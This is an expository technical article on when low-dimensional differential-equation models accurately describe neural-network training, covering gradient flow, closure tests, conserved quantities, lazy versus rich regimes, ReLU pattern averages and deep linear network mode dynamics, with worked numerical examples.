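# Low-Dimensional Differential-Equation Models of Neural-Network Training: When They Are Accurate and What They Miss

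## What it means to describe training with a few variables

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the function's outputs closer to the desired ones. The best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, so a complete description of training needs one equation per weight, and large networks have hundreds of billions of weights. For some networks, though, a few equations are enough to track the quantities a researcher cares about, such as the network's error or the distance between its internal representations of two inputs. These equations are called a low-dimensional model of training. Some such models are proven to be exact, while others are rough approximations with constants fitted to data, and it is not always obvious from the equations which kind a model is.

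Physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking each molecule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural-network training will get a similar theory, which they call learning mechanics. They point out that the obstacle is complexity, not hidden information, because the update rule is explicit and anyone running the experiment can record every weight. They want a theory partly out of scientific curiosity about learning, in brains as well as machines, and partly because engineers still choose many training settings by trial and error. On safety, they argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables worth watching.

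### From weights to gradient flow

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x, where θ is the list of all its weights. In a layered network each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number. The ReLU function, for example, replaces negative numbers by zero. A data set supplies inputs xᵢ with target outputs yᵢ, and a loss function measures the mismatch. A common choice is the squared-error loss:

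L(θ) = ½ × the average over i of ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L. The number η is the step size, or learning rate. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth curve that solves

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

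*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses gradient flow to approximate both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The approximation is accurate only when the steps are small.

Gradient flow for a network with a million weights is a set of a million coupled differential equations, called the full system. A smaller model instead tracks reduced variables, which are numbers computed from the weights.

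Many reduced variables come from splitting the network at a hidden layer, as *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) does. The layers up to the split form the encoder, which maps an input to a vector of hidden activity called its representation. The remaining layers form the decoder, which maps the representation to an output. For any two inputs, one can then measure how far apart their representations are (the representation distance) and how far apart the network's predictions are (the output difference).

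### Two networks that agree on two numbers

A linear network with four weights is enough to show what can go wrong. It has one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights W = (W₁, W₂) connect the input to the hidden units, and v = (v₁, v₂) connect the hidden units to the output. If two inputs differ by 1, their hidden representations differ by the vector W and their outputs differ by v·W = v₁W₁ + v₂W₂. Training should make the outputs differ by 2, so the loss is ½(v·W − 2)².

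Suppose an observer records only the squared representation distance ‖W‖² and the output difference v·W. In setting A the weights start at W = (1, 0) and v = (1, 0). In setting B they start at W = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Both recorded numbers equal 1 in both settings. Gradient flow moves the weights according to

dW/dt = (2 − v·W) v and dv/dt = (2 − v·W) W,

and the product rule then gives the speed of the output difference:

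d(v·W)/dt = (2 − v·W)(‖W‖² + ‖v‖²).

At the start, the bracket 2 − v·W equals 1 in both settings, but the sum of squared norms is 1 + 1 = 2 in A and 1 + 2 = 3 in B. The output difference therefore begins changing at different rates, and the two runs never again agree on both recorded numbers.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared representation distance at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Output difference at the start | 1 | 1 |
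| Initial speed of the output difference | 2 | 3 |
| Time until the output difference reaches 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Squared representation distance at the end | 2 | 1.79 |

No equation written in the two recorded numbers alone can produce both columns. They do not form a closed system, meaning a set of reduced variables whose rates of change depend only on those variables and on fixed constants. The culprit is the weight v₂. In setting B it has no effect on the output at first, because W₂ is zero, but it makes W₂ grow, and the representation difference turns as well as lengthens. (The three-variable model of van Rossem and Saxe assumes that representations do not rotate, so setting B falls outside it.)

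Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* that this test applies generally. Under mild smoothness conditions, a set of reduced variables closes if and only if any two weight settings that agree on the variables also agree on the variables' velocities. A single pair like A and B, which agree on the variables but not on their velocities, therefore rules out a candidate set.

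In this example the repair is easy. Write q for the output difference and K for the sum ‖W‖² + ‖v‖². Then

dq/dt = (2 − q)K and dK/dt = 4q(2 − q),

and nothing else appears on the right-hand sides. The representation distance comes along for free, because ‖W‖² − ‖v‖² is a conserved quantity, one that gradient flow leaves constant. The same two equations hold with a thousand hidden units, where they replace two thousand. Wang and colleagues derive the identical pair for a network with just two weights, and there two variables save nothing. A system can be closed without being any smaller than what it replaces.

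### Initialization scale, plateaus, and rich and lazy training

The course of a training run depends heavily on the initialization scale, the typical size of the weights before training begins. If the four-weight network starts at W = v = (0.01, 0), the output difference is 0.0001 and at first barely changes, because K is tiny. It takes about 1.93 units of time to reach 0.2, while the loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.62. Over the next 1.10 units, the output difference rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 0.02. The long period of slow progress before the fast drop in loss is called a plateau. Making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by about 1.15 units.

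That logarithmic growth comes from having two small layers. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies deep networks with smooth activation functions in which the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. If the target has some linear correlation with the input, the time to leave the first plateau grows like log(1/ε) when r is 2 and like 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. With three small layers, making ε ten times smaller therefore makes the plateau last roughly ten times as long. The layers that start at ordinary size change the constant factor but not the exponent.

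Suppose the four-weight network instead starts from a large initialization, W = (10, 0) and v = (0.1, 10). The output difference is again 1, but K starts at 200.01 and rises only to 200.04 by the end of training. K is effectively constant, so the equation for q is effectively linear and the error decays exponentially with no plateau. The squared representation distance grows only from 100 to 100.015, whereas it doubled in setting A.

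Chizat and colleagues called runs like the large-start one lazy training. Training is lazy if the network and its linearization, the straight-line approximation to its outputs around the starting weights, follow nearly the same path until training stops. This happens when the loss can fall a long way before the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights change much. In the rich regime, those derivatives do change, and the task reshapes the internal representation.

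Simon and colleagues reproduce Chizat and colleagues' demonstration of the contrast. A network with 200 hidden ReLU neurons learns to imitate a fixed network with three, in two runs that differ only in a constant multiplying the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the fixed network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also drops, but the weights hardly move.

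Whether a network trains lazily or richly depends on the relative scale of its layers as well as the overall scale of its initial weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that a network with small initial weights can still train lazily if some layers start much larger than others, and *Get rich quick* (2024) adds that in nonlinear networks such imbalance can make training either lazier or richer. "Rich" and "lazy" are therefore better seen as the ends of a range. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that for some tasks the middle of that range generalizes best to new data.

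The usefulness of a reduced model depends on the training regime. Lazy training is easy to reduce, because a constant K (in general a constant matrix, the tangent kernel) makes the equations for the outputs linear and closed. But representations do not change in such a model, so it explains little about how they form. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, which makes it doubtful that lazy training explains the success of such networks in practice.

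### What a reduced model can claim

The strongest claim about a reduced model is that it is exact from a stated starting point. The equations for q and K are exact in this sense for gradient flow on that loss. Wang and colleagues give a nonlinear example, a network with 240 hidden ReLU neurons and 720 weights, trained on three examples. They group the neurons by which of the three inputs activate them and track five averages per group. Three groups are occupied, so the reduced model has 15 variables. Its equations reproduce the outputs of gradient flow on all 720 weights to about 10⁻¹³, the level of numerical rounding. This exactness is guaranteed only until a neuron switches on or off for a training input, which changes the grouping. No neuron switched in their comparison, which ran from time 0 to 0.17.

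Other models are accurate in a limit, with an error that vanishes as the network's width or input dimension goes to infinity, or as its initial weights go to zero. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) studies summary statistics of stochastic gradient descent that form a closed system only as the dimension grows. Limit theorems don't give the size of the error for a particular finite network. Chizat and colleagues show that when a network starts with zero output and its output is multiplied by α, the gap between the network and its linearization over a fixed training time shrinks like 1/α. In the general case, the constant in that bound can grow exponentially with training time, so a large α doesn't guarantee a small gap over a long run.

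A reduced model may also match training only after its constants are fitted. Van Rossem and Saxe use two effective learning rates to represent everything about the architecture that their equations leave out, and choose these rates so that the model's curves match a measured run. Matching that run is weak evidence for the model, since a flexible enough model can fit many curves. The evidence is much stronger if the model still matches training in a different situation with the same constants.

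A single paper can make more than one of these claims. Rawal and DeWeese prove their escape law in the limit of small initial weights, but the theorem does not determine a multiplicative constant. They set this constant using runs at the smallest initialization scale, then predict the escape times at the other scales, for one to six small layers.

### Measuring the accuracy

The simplest measure is the error along the curve, which is the gap between the reduced variable and the same quantity in the full system throughout the run. The figure of 10⁻¹³ is the largest output error in that comparison. Wang and colleagues compared the same flow with a lazy approximation, which freezes the kernel at its initial value, and the approximation's error grew during training.

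A model that predicts the right shape but slightly wrong timing can have a large error along the curve. For example, if a model of the four-weight network assumes initial weights of 0.02 when the true value is 0.01, it predicts practically the same drop 0.35 time units early, but the predicted and true outputs differ by as much as 0.67, a third of the target. It therefore makes sense to measure the timing of drops separately for runs with plateaus.

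A model can also be tested on the end state of training, but the result depends on which variable is compared. Settings A and B finish with the same output difference, 2, so a model that predicted the same end state for both could be right about the final outputs. It could not be right about the final representation distance in both settings, because the squared distances differ by about a tenth.

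The most important test of a model with fitted constants is how well it predicts cases it was not fitted to. Van Rossem and Saxe fitted their two rates at one pair of input and target distances, then used those rates to predict the final representation distance for other pairs.

### What solvable settings can and cannot show

Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of training to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple cases that physicists can solve fully and use to learn what to look for elsewhere. Their main example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It learns the strongest components of a task before the weaker ones. Nonlinear networks often follow a similar order, learning simpler functions before more complex ones.

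A deep linear network can only compute linear functions of its input. A linearized network can compute nonlinear functions, but it doesn't capture feature learning and often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. Models that are nonlinear in both the weights and the data exist for particular cases, such as inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but each describes only part of what happens in training. No common framework unites them, and finding one is first on the paper's list of open problems.

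Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that all of this is primitive compared with a large language model. They say that building up to such models will take considerable time, but that theories of small pieces are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for carrying training settings from small networks to large ones, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and new optimizers. None of these is a small, closed set of equations describing a training run. The case for models of that kind still depends on the mechanisms they reveal and on whether those mechanisms also occur in networks that nobody can solve.

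## When a small set of variables is exactly sufficient

The equations of the four-weight network closed only when they included a second variable, K, as well as the output difference. Every network has a counterpart of K, and the conditions under which that counterpart can be dropped show which sets of variables are sufficient on their own.

### The projected equation

Suppose the loss depends on the weights θ only through a list of reduced variables z, so that L(θ) = f(z). For example, z could be the outputs on the training inputs or, in a linear network, the product of the weight matrices. It could not be the representation distance alone, because that does not determine the loss.

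Let J be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the weights, with one row per reduced variable and one column per weight. The reduced variables move at velocity J dθ/dt, gradient flow sets dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and the chain rule gives ∇L(θ) = Jᵀ∇f(z). Together these make

dz/dt = −M ∇f(z), with M = JJᵀ.

Each entry of the mobility matrix M is the inner product of two variables' gradients, so it measures how much moving the weights along one variable's gradient changes the other variable. If the variables z are the network's outputs, M is the tangent kernel. In the four-weight network, M is the single number K.

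This equation is exact for any network, but M depends on all the weights, so the equation is a reduced model only if M can be worked out from z. This requires that any two weight settings with equal z also have equal M, but only if training can reach both from the same start. For one fixed loss, as Wang and colleagues note, the two settings need only have the same velocity M∇f(z), even if some entries of M differ.

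### One equation for the product network

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and w, and computes z = aw. With a target of 2 and the loss ½(z − 2)², gradient flow is

da/dt = (2 − z)w and dw/dt = (2 − z)a,

so z moves at speed (2 − z)(a² + w²) and the mobility is a² + w². Wang and colleagues compare the states (a, w) = (1, 1) and (2, ½). Both have output 1, but their mobilities are 2 and 4.25, so the output alone does not determine its own speed.

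No run can pass through both states, however. The rate of change of a² − w² is 2(2 − z)(aw − wa), which is zero. Call this conserved quantity λ. It equals 0 at the first state and 3.75 at the second. Since (a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w², the mobility is √(λ² + 4z²), and the whole system shrinks to

dz/dt = (2 − z)√(λ² + 4z²).

One equation replaces two, and the starting weights determine its constant λ. The same argument works for any other smooth loss f(z), with −f′(z) in place of 2 − z and the square root unchanged.

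The formula also shows when the main alternative, the lazy approximation, is good enough. This approximation freezes the kernel, which here means treating the square root as a constant.

| Start (a, w) | Output at start | λ | Mobility, start to end | Time until output reaches 1.9 | Same time with frozen mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 99.99 | 100.01 to 100.07 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
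| (2, ½) | 1 | 3.75 | 4.25 to 5.48 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 to 4 | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 4 | 2.41 | 300 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 4 | 3.56 | 30,000 |

A frozen kernel works if λ is large compared with the outputs that training passes through, which happens when one layer starts much larger than the other. It fails badly from small starts, but ignoring λ isn't safe there either. In the last two rows, λ is tiny compared with the final mobility, but setting it to zero would make the mobility vanish at z = 0 and leave the output stuck there.

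Conserved quantities can also guarantee a minimum rate of convergence. The mobility never falls below |λ|, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2|λ|t). *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) extends this argument to two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs, where the eigenvalues of a conserved matrix replace λ.

### Conserved quantities in larger networks

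A conserved quantity must stay constant whatever the data. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) give a direct test for this in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*. The gradient of the quantity must be perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on every possible training example. In the product network, the quantity's gradient is (2a, −2w) and the loss gradient is always a multiple of (w, a), so their inner product is zero.

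Their main illustration is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Write V for the weights into the hidden units and U for the weights out of them, with one column per hidden unit, so that the network computes UVᵀx. Every entry of the matrix

S = UᵀU − VᵀV

stays constant. The two diagonal entries give, for each hidden unit, the total squared weight going out minus the total squared weight coming in. The off-diagonal entry compares the two units: it is the inner product of their outgoing weights minus that of their incoming weights. S is symmetric, so it supplies three conserved quantities for eight weights.

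Deeper linear networks have one such matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, and a balanced initialization makes all of them zero. These conserved quantities can be redundant. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that in a network with one input and one output, the entries of S outnumber the weights once there are more than three hidden units, so the entries cannot all be independent.

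ReLU networks conserve fewer quantities. For each hidden neuron, the sum of the squared outgoing weights minus the sum of the squared incoming weights stays constant, but the quantities that compare two neurons do not. *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) proves that this list of one quantity per hidden neuron is complete for fully connected ReLU networks with at least two neurons in every layer, provided that at most one weight is zero.

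These conserved quantities are related to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. For example, doubling a and halving w does not change aw, and this rescaling corresponds to the conservation of a² − w². Not every symmetry yields a conserved quantity. For the network with eight weights, Nguyen and Montúfar list four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. The exception is a rotation that mixes the two hidden units. A symmetry yields a conserved quantity only if the direction in which it moves the weights is the gradient of some function, and the rotation's direction is not.

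All of this relies on gradient flow. With finite steps, λ and S drift.

### Three levels of sufficiency

Marcotte and colleagues ask when conserved quantities do for a general network what λ did for the product network. They define three properties of a starting point, each implying the next:

- **Recoverability.** The reduced variables and the conserved quantities together determine every individual weight, at least near the start.
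- **Intrinsic metric.** They determine the mobility matrix, though perhaps not the weights, at every nearby weight setting with the same conserved values.
- **Intrinsic dynamics.** The reduced variables determine the mobility matrix along the runs that gradient flow can actually take from this start, for every smooth loss.

The product network has the strongest property, because λ and z determine its weights up to sign: a² = (√(λ² + 4z²) + λ)/2 and w² = (√(λ² + 4z²) − λ)/2. The initial weights determine the signs locally.

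For ReLU networks, the paper uses path variables, each the product of the weights along a path through the network to the output. In a network with one hidden layer, a path variable is a hidden neuron's incoming weight or bias times one of its outgoing weights. Marcotte and colleagues prove that if no weight is zero, path variables have the recoverability property locally. The result covers ReLU networks of any depth, including those with skip connections and max-pooling. As long as the same neurons stay active on each training input, the path variables also determine the loss, so their equations close.

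However, the path variables hardly reduce the number of dimensions. With D weights and k hidden neurons, they still have D − k degrees of freedom, so the ReLU network from the previous section, with 720 weights and 240 hidden neurons, would go down to 480. Even in a three-layer network with one input and one output, one has to solve coupled quadratic equations to find some of the quantities in the mobility.

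Linear networks allow a much larger reduction in the number of variables, because their loss depends only on the product matrix Z = UVᵀ. However, Z and the conserved quantities may not determine the mobility. In the two-by-two network, for example, there are eight weights and three conserved quantities, which leaves five directions of movement, but Z has only four entries. At least one of these directions therefore changes the weights without changing Z or the conserved quantities.

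If S is a multiple of the identity matrix, moving in this invisible direction rotates the hidden units, which leaves the mobility unchanged. This rotation is the same symmetry that produced no conserved quantity. For any other S, moving in the invisible direction rescales some combinations of hidden units relative to others, which changes the mobility. Marcotte and colleagues call the condition S = λI a relaxed balanced initialization. Ordinary balance is the case λ = 0.

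Relaxed balance provably gives a closed equation for Z if both weight matrices have full rank and the hidden layer is no wider than the smaller of the input and the output. This equation is a matrix version of the one for the product network. When the loss pushes Z along a single singular direction with singular value s, the mobility is again √(λ² + 4s²). This formula is the starting point for the exact solutions of deep linear networks.

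Relaxed balance is also necessary if the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and the output and closure must hold even for piecewise-smooth losses. These results also apply to products of weight matrices inside attention layers.

Zhang and Peyré give two states of a network with two inputs and two outputs. Both have Z = 0 and the same eigenvalues of the conserved matrix. Only the top left entry of Z has to change to reach the target, and it initially changes at speed 4 in one state and speed 5 in the other. The speeds differ because the input weights feeding the relevant direction have a different total size in each state. The output and the conserved eigenvalues are therefore not enough in general to determine how Z changes, though the example doesn't show that training from one start could reach both states.

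One input and one output form an exception, whatever the hidden width. Marcotte and colleagues show that the mobility is then

√(2 tr(S²) − (tr S)² + 4z²),

where S is the outer product of the outgoing weights with themselves minus that of the incoming weights, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Settings A and B of the four-weight network fit this formula. The constant part under the root is 0 in A and 5 in B, which gives the initial speeds of 2 and 3 found earlier. So K was never needed as a separate variable, provided that the observer computes this constant from the starting weights.

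### Wide networks with random weights

Marcotte and colleagues left open the case of a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output, which is common in practice. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) settles this case for two-layer products whose weight matrices both have full row rank.

The equations close in Z alone for two families of initializations. In the first, the incoming and outgoing weights together span as few hidden directions as their ranks allow, and the conserved matrix S acts as the same multiple of the identity on all of them. In the second, the weights span as many independent hidden directions as there are inputs and outputs combined, and the nonzero eigenvalues of S take exactly two values, one positive and one negative. The equations do not close in Z alone when the number of directions is between these two extremes.

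A random matrix almost never meets these conditions, because its eigenvalues are all different. Tao proves that exact closure has probability zero if the starting weights come from any continuous probability distribution. The exception is a network with one input and one output, where closure has probability one because S has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so no eigenvalues need to be equal.

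This strong negative result applies to a strict requirement, that a single mobility function work exactly for every smooth loss. Tao leaves open whether a wide network can close approximately. That question matters for small random weights because they start nearly balanced. The table above suggests some caution, since a small λ has almost no effect on the end of a run but determines how long the plateau lasts.

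Closure for one particular loss is also an open question. With a fixed loss and a fixed start, the loss keeps falling until training stops, so z never returns to an earlier value, and M is automatically a function of z along that run. But finding this function requires the full run, so it is useless for prediction. A loss-specific reduction is useful only if the same formula also works for other starts or targets.

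Tao's examples show that closure can depend on which losses are tested. If the gradients of the reduced variables are linearly independent at the start, closure always holds locally when only linear losses are tested. For one pair of variables computed from three weights, closure holds for linear losses but fails when the test also includes squared errors with different targets.

The other way to close the equations is to keep more variables. Zhang and Peyré track the covariance of the weights. For every pair of weights attached to the same hidden unit, they average the product over all hidden units. One block of this matrix is the network's input-output map, and the other two blocks give the mobility. With these variables, the equations for two-layer linear networks close for every initialization, and the number of equations does not depend on the width.

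In their experiments with 16 inputs and 9 outputs, the covariance has 325 distinct entries, while the widest network, with 2,048 hidden units, has 51,200 weights. The covariance grows with the size of the input, though. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, it would have 315,615 distinct entries, which is fewer than the number of weights only if the network has more than about 400 hidden units.

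### Five averages per activation pattern

The covariance trick fails for a ReLU network as a whole, because different neurons respond to different inputs. Wang and colleagues get around this with their groups of neurons, one for each activation pattern. In their network, each neuron has an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight a. Until a neuron switches, all neurons in a group obey the same linear equations:

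da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa.

The number q is the sum of the current output errors over the inputs on which the group is active, and p is the same sum with each error multiplied by its input value. Both are the same for every neuron in the group.

The derivative of a product of two weights is therefore a linear combination of such products. For example, the derivative of aw is p(a² + w²) + q·wb. Averaging over the group preserves this structure, and five averages are enough: those of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b². The first two determine the group's contribution to the outputs, and the other three determine its contribution to the tangent kernel.

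This is why the 15 equations matched the 720-weight network to rounding error. The frozen kernel's predictions diverged from the network's because the true kernel changed even though no neuron switched. The five averages follow that change exactly.

The match covers only three inputs and a short run in which no neuron switches groups. A neuron that switches brings its own weights into the new group, and those weights can't be determined from the averages. Nor can the averages be used to predict a switch, so Wang and colleagues checked the distance to the nearest switch on the full run.

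More inputs would also make the reduced model larger. When the inputs lie on a number line, a ReLU neuron is active on one side of a threshold, so N inputs allow up to 2N activation patterns and 10N averages. With a few hundred inputs, 240 neurons could have so many different patterns that there would be more averages than weights.

The same five averages work for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Other piecewise-linear activation functions need eight averages per pattern. Wang and colleagues do not claim a comparable closure for smooth functions such as GELU.

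The 15 averages determine the network's outputs on the three training inputs but do not reliably determine its outputs on other inputs. As a function of its input, a network with m ReLU neurons is a line with up to m kinks, and each kink's position and change of slope can vary independently. Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth reduced model needs at least 2m variables, two thirds of the 3m weights, to reproduce the whole function exactly. For 240 neurons, the minimum is 480, exactly the number that remains when path variables replace the weights. A much smaller set of variables can predict performance on new data only approximately or only for a few chosen test inputs.

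### How errors grow

Exact equations still need correct starting values. The five-average equations are the same at every width, so two randomly initialized networks with the same occupied patterns differ only in their initial averages. Each average combines many independent neurons, so its random error shrinks like m^(−1/2) as the width m grows, and halving the error takes a network four times as wide. Wang and colleagues tested this with 36 random starts at each of six widths from 60 to 1,920. The initial error fell with width with a fitted exponent of −0.49, and the largest output error with an exponent of −0.50.

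To connect the initial error with the later one, they use a standard bound. Suppose the reduced variables start with an error of at most δ, the reduced equations give velocities that are wrong by at most ε, and moving the variables by some distance changes the velocity by at most L times that distance. Up to time T, the error is then at most

e^(LT)(δ + Tε).

A gap between the true and predicted values changes the velocity, which can widen the gap, so the error can compound. In the ReLU comparison across widths, ε is zero and only δ matters. For an approximate model, ε stands for everything the reduced equations leave out.

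The exponential makes the bound weak for long runs. In the product network with λ = 0 and outputs between 0 and 2, L is 4. An initial output error of 0.001 then gives a bound of 0.055 at time 1 and 163 at time 3. The bound at time 3 is useless because two outputs in this range can differ by at most 2.

If the true output starts at 0.001 and the model's starts at 0.002, the actual error grows almost exponentially on the plateau, peaks at 0.34 during the fast rise, and then disappears because both outputs end at 2. The bound is realistic for the plateau but far too pessimistic afterwards. We therefore cannot infer from a small error over a short window, like the one in the ReLU comparison, whether the error will later grow or shrink.

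### Sets that training never leaves

The reductions so far work by projection. Many weight settings share the same z, and one equation covers all of them as long as their conserved values agree. A model can also be small because the weights stay inside a smaller set. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) studies sets that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the data and the loss function.

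A simple example is a network with two hidden neurons and exponential activation, a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x). If the two neurons start with identical weights, their gradients are identical, so their weights stay identical throughout training. The network then behaves as if it had one hidden neuron, and two equations describe all four weights.

This behaviour arises because swapping the two neurons does not change the network's function. The weight settings unchanged by the swap form the invariant set. Zhao and colleagues prove that in generic two-layer networks with smooth activations, all such sets come from symmetries of this kind. In the two-neuron example, the set where the neurons are identical is the only invariant set with fewer dimensions than the full weight space. The network therefore has no conserved quantity, because fixing the value of one would define another such set. This shows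 that an invariant set can reduce the number of variables even when there are no conserved quantities to use for projection.

The reduction is exact only on the set, and a random start drawn from a continuous distribution lands there with probability zero. Zhao and colleagues argue that a start close to the set still follows the smaller description approximately, and does so for longer the closer it is. This follows from the same reasoning as the error bound. The run is guaranteed to stay close only if the set is also stable, meaning that training shrinks small departures from it or at least keeps them small.

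The product network has one invariant line of each kind. On the line a = w the weights are equal, and on the line a = −w they are opposite. Gradient flow preserves both, but departures from them behave differently:

d(a − w)/dt = −(2 − z)(a − w) and d(a + w)/dt = (2 − z)(a + w).

While the output is below its target of 2, a − w shrinks in magnitude and a + w grows. A run that starts near the line a = w therefore moves closer to it, while one that starts near a = −w moves away from that line. The product (a − w)(a + w) = λ is constant, so a + w doubles in the time a − w takes to halve.

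A run from (1, −1) stays on the line a = −w and converges to the origin, a saddle point where the output is 0. A run from (1, −0.99) also moves toward the origin at first, but its output crosses 0 after about 1.2 units of time, reaches 1.9 after about 3.5 and converges to 2. A reduced model of the line a = −w would be exactly right for the first run but would wrongly predict that the second also ends with output 0.

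With a target of −2, the two lines swap roles. While the output is above the target, a = −w attracts nearby runs and a = w repels them. The architecture alone makes both lines invariant, but the data determines which one a real run will follow.

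## Deep linear networks: one equation per mode

Relaxed balance gives a closed equation for the product of two weight matrices, but this equation still has one unknown for every entry of the product. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and the weights start small, the equation splits into separate equations, each with one unknown and an explicit solution. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used this reduction to study how a network learns which properties belong to which items. They had published an earlier version in 2013.

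### From two matrices to separate modes

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. With squared error, gradient flow depends on the data only through two averages. One is the input covariance C, the average of xxᵀ. The other is the input-output correlation Σ, the average of yxᵀ, where y is the target. The weights obey

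τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁C) and τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ.

Here t is the number of passes through the training set, and the time constant τ is 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of examples.

The derivation now requires whitened inputs, meaning that every input component has variance 1 and no two components are correlated, so C is the identity matrix. The bracket becomes Σ − W₂W₁, so training moves W₂W₁ towards Σ.

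Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which here reads

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Each term is a mode, and its singular value s measures how strongly its input direction predicts its output direction.

Suppose the starting weights are aligned with the modes. Each mode then has its own direction in the hidden layer. W₁ carries the mode's input direction to that hidden direction with strength c, and W₂ carries the hidden direction on to the output direction with strength d. Because all these directions are perpendicular, the modes do not affect one another, and the weights stay aligned. Each mode obeys

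τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

These are the equations of the product network from the previous section, with s in place of the target 2. An aligned network with whitened inputs is therefore a collection of independent two-weight networks.

Balanced initialization makes c and d equal. If a = cd is the strength of the whole mode, the product rule gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a), and since c² = d² = a,

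τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Moving everything that contains a to one side and integrating gives the time that the mode takes to go from strength a₀ to strength a_f:

t = (τ/2s) ln[a_f(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a_f))].

Solving for the strength gives

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

This curve is S-shaped. While a is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, and once a is close to s, the remaining gap s − a shrinks exponentially at the same rate.

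### Two modes with numbers

Take τ = 1 and two modes with singular values 3 and 1, both starting at strength 0.001. Apart from error that no linear network could remove, the loss is half the sum of the squared gaps between each mode's strength and its singular value.

| Time | Strength of the mode with s = 3 | Strength of the mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
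| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The stronger mode grows from 10% to 90% of its final strength between times 0.97 and 1.70. The weaker mode does so between 2.35 and 4.55, so the network has nearly finished learning the stronger mode before the weaker one becomes noticeable.

With this start, the pause between the two drops is short. If both modes start at 10⁻⁶ instead, the loss falls only from 0.54 to 0.41 over almost three units of time, but each mode still takes as long to rise from 10% to 90% as before. Saxe and colleagues prove that the rise's share of the total training time approaches zero as the starting strength goes to zero.

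In a network with a single weight matrix, each mode obeys τ db/dt = s − b, so both modes close 90% of their gap to s by time 2.3τ, whatever their singular values. The deep network learns one mode before the other because each mode's strength is the product of two strengths that start small.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the order of learning with four items and seven features. All four items share one feature, each of the two pairs has a feature of its own, and so does each item. The singular values are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. The strongest mode captures what the items have in common, the next separates the two pairs, and the last two separate the items within each pair. The network therefore learns broad categories before fine distinctions. In their simulation, a network with 16 hidden units and small random starting weights stayed close to the formula, although random weights are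 not exactly aligned or balanced.

### More layers

With N weight matrices that all carry a mode at the same strength b, the total strength is a = bᴺ. Each layer's strength changes at a speed of (s − a) times the product of the other layers' strengths, and adding up the layers' contributions gives

τ da/dt = N(s − a)a^(2 − 2/N).

For N = 1 and N = 2, this reduces to the equations above. With three or more matrices, the exponent of a is greater than 1, so a small mode grows more slowly than exponentially at first. If every layer starts at strength ε, the plateau lasts about τ/((N − 2)s ε^(N−2)). This is Rawal and DeWeese's power law for the case where all layers start small.

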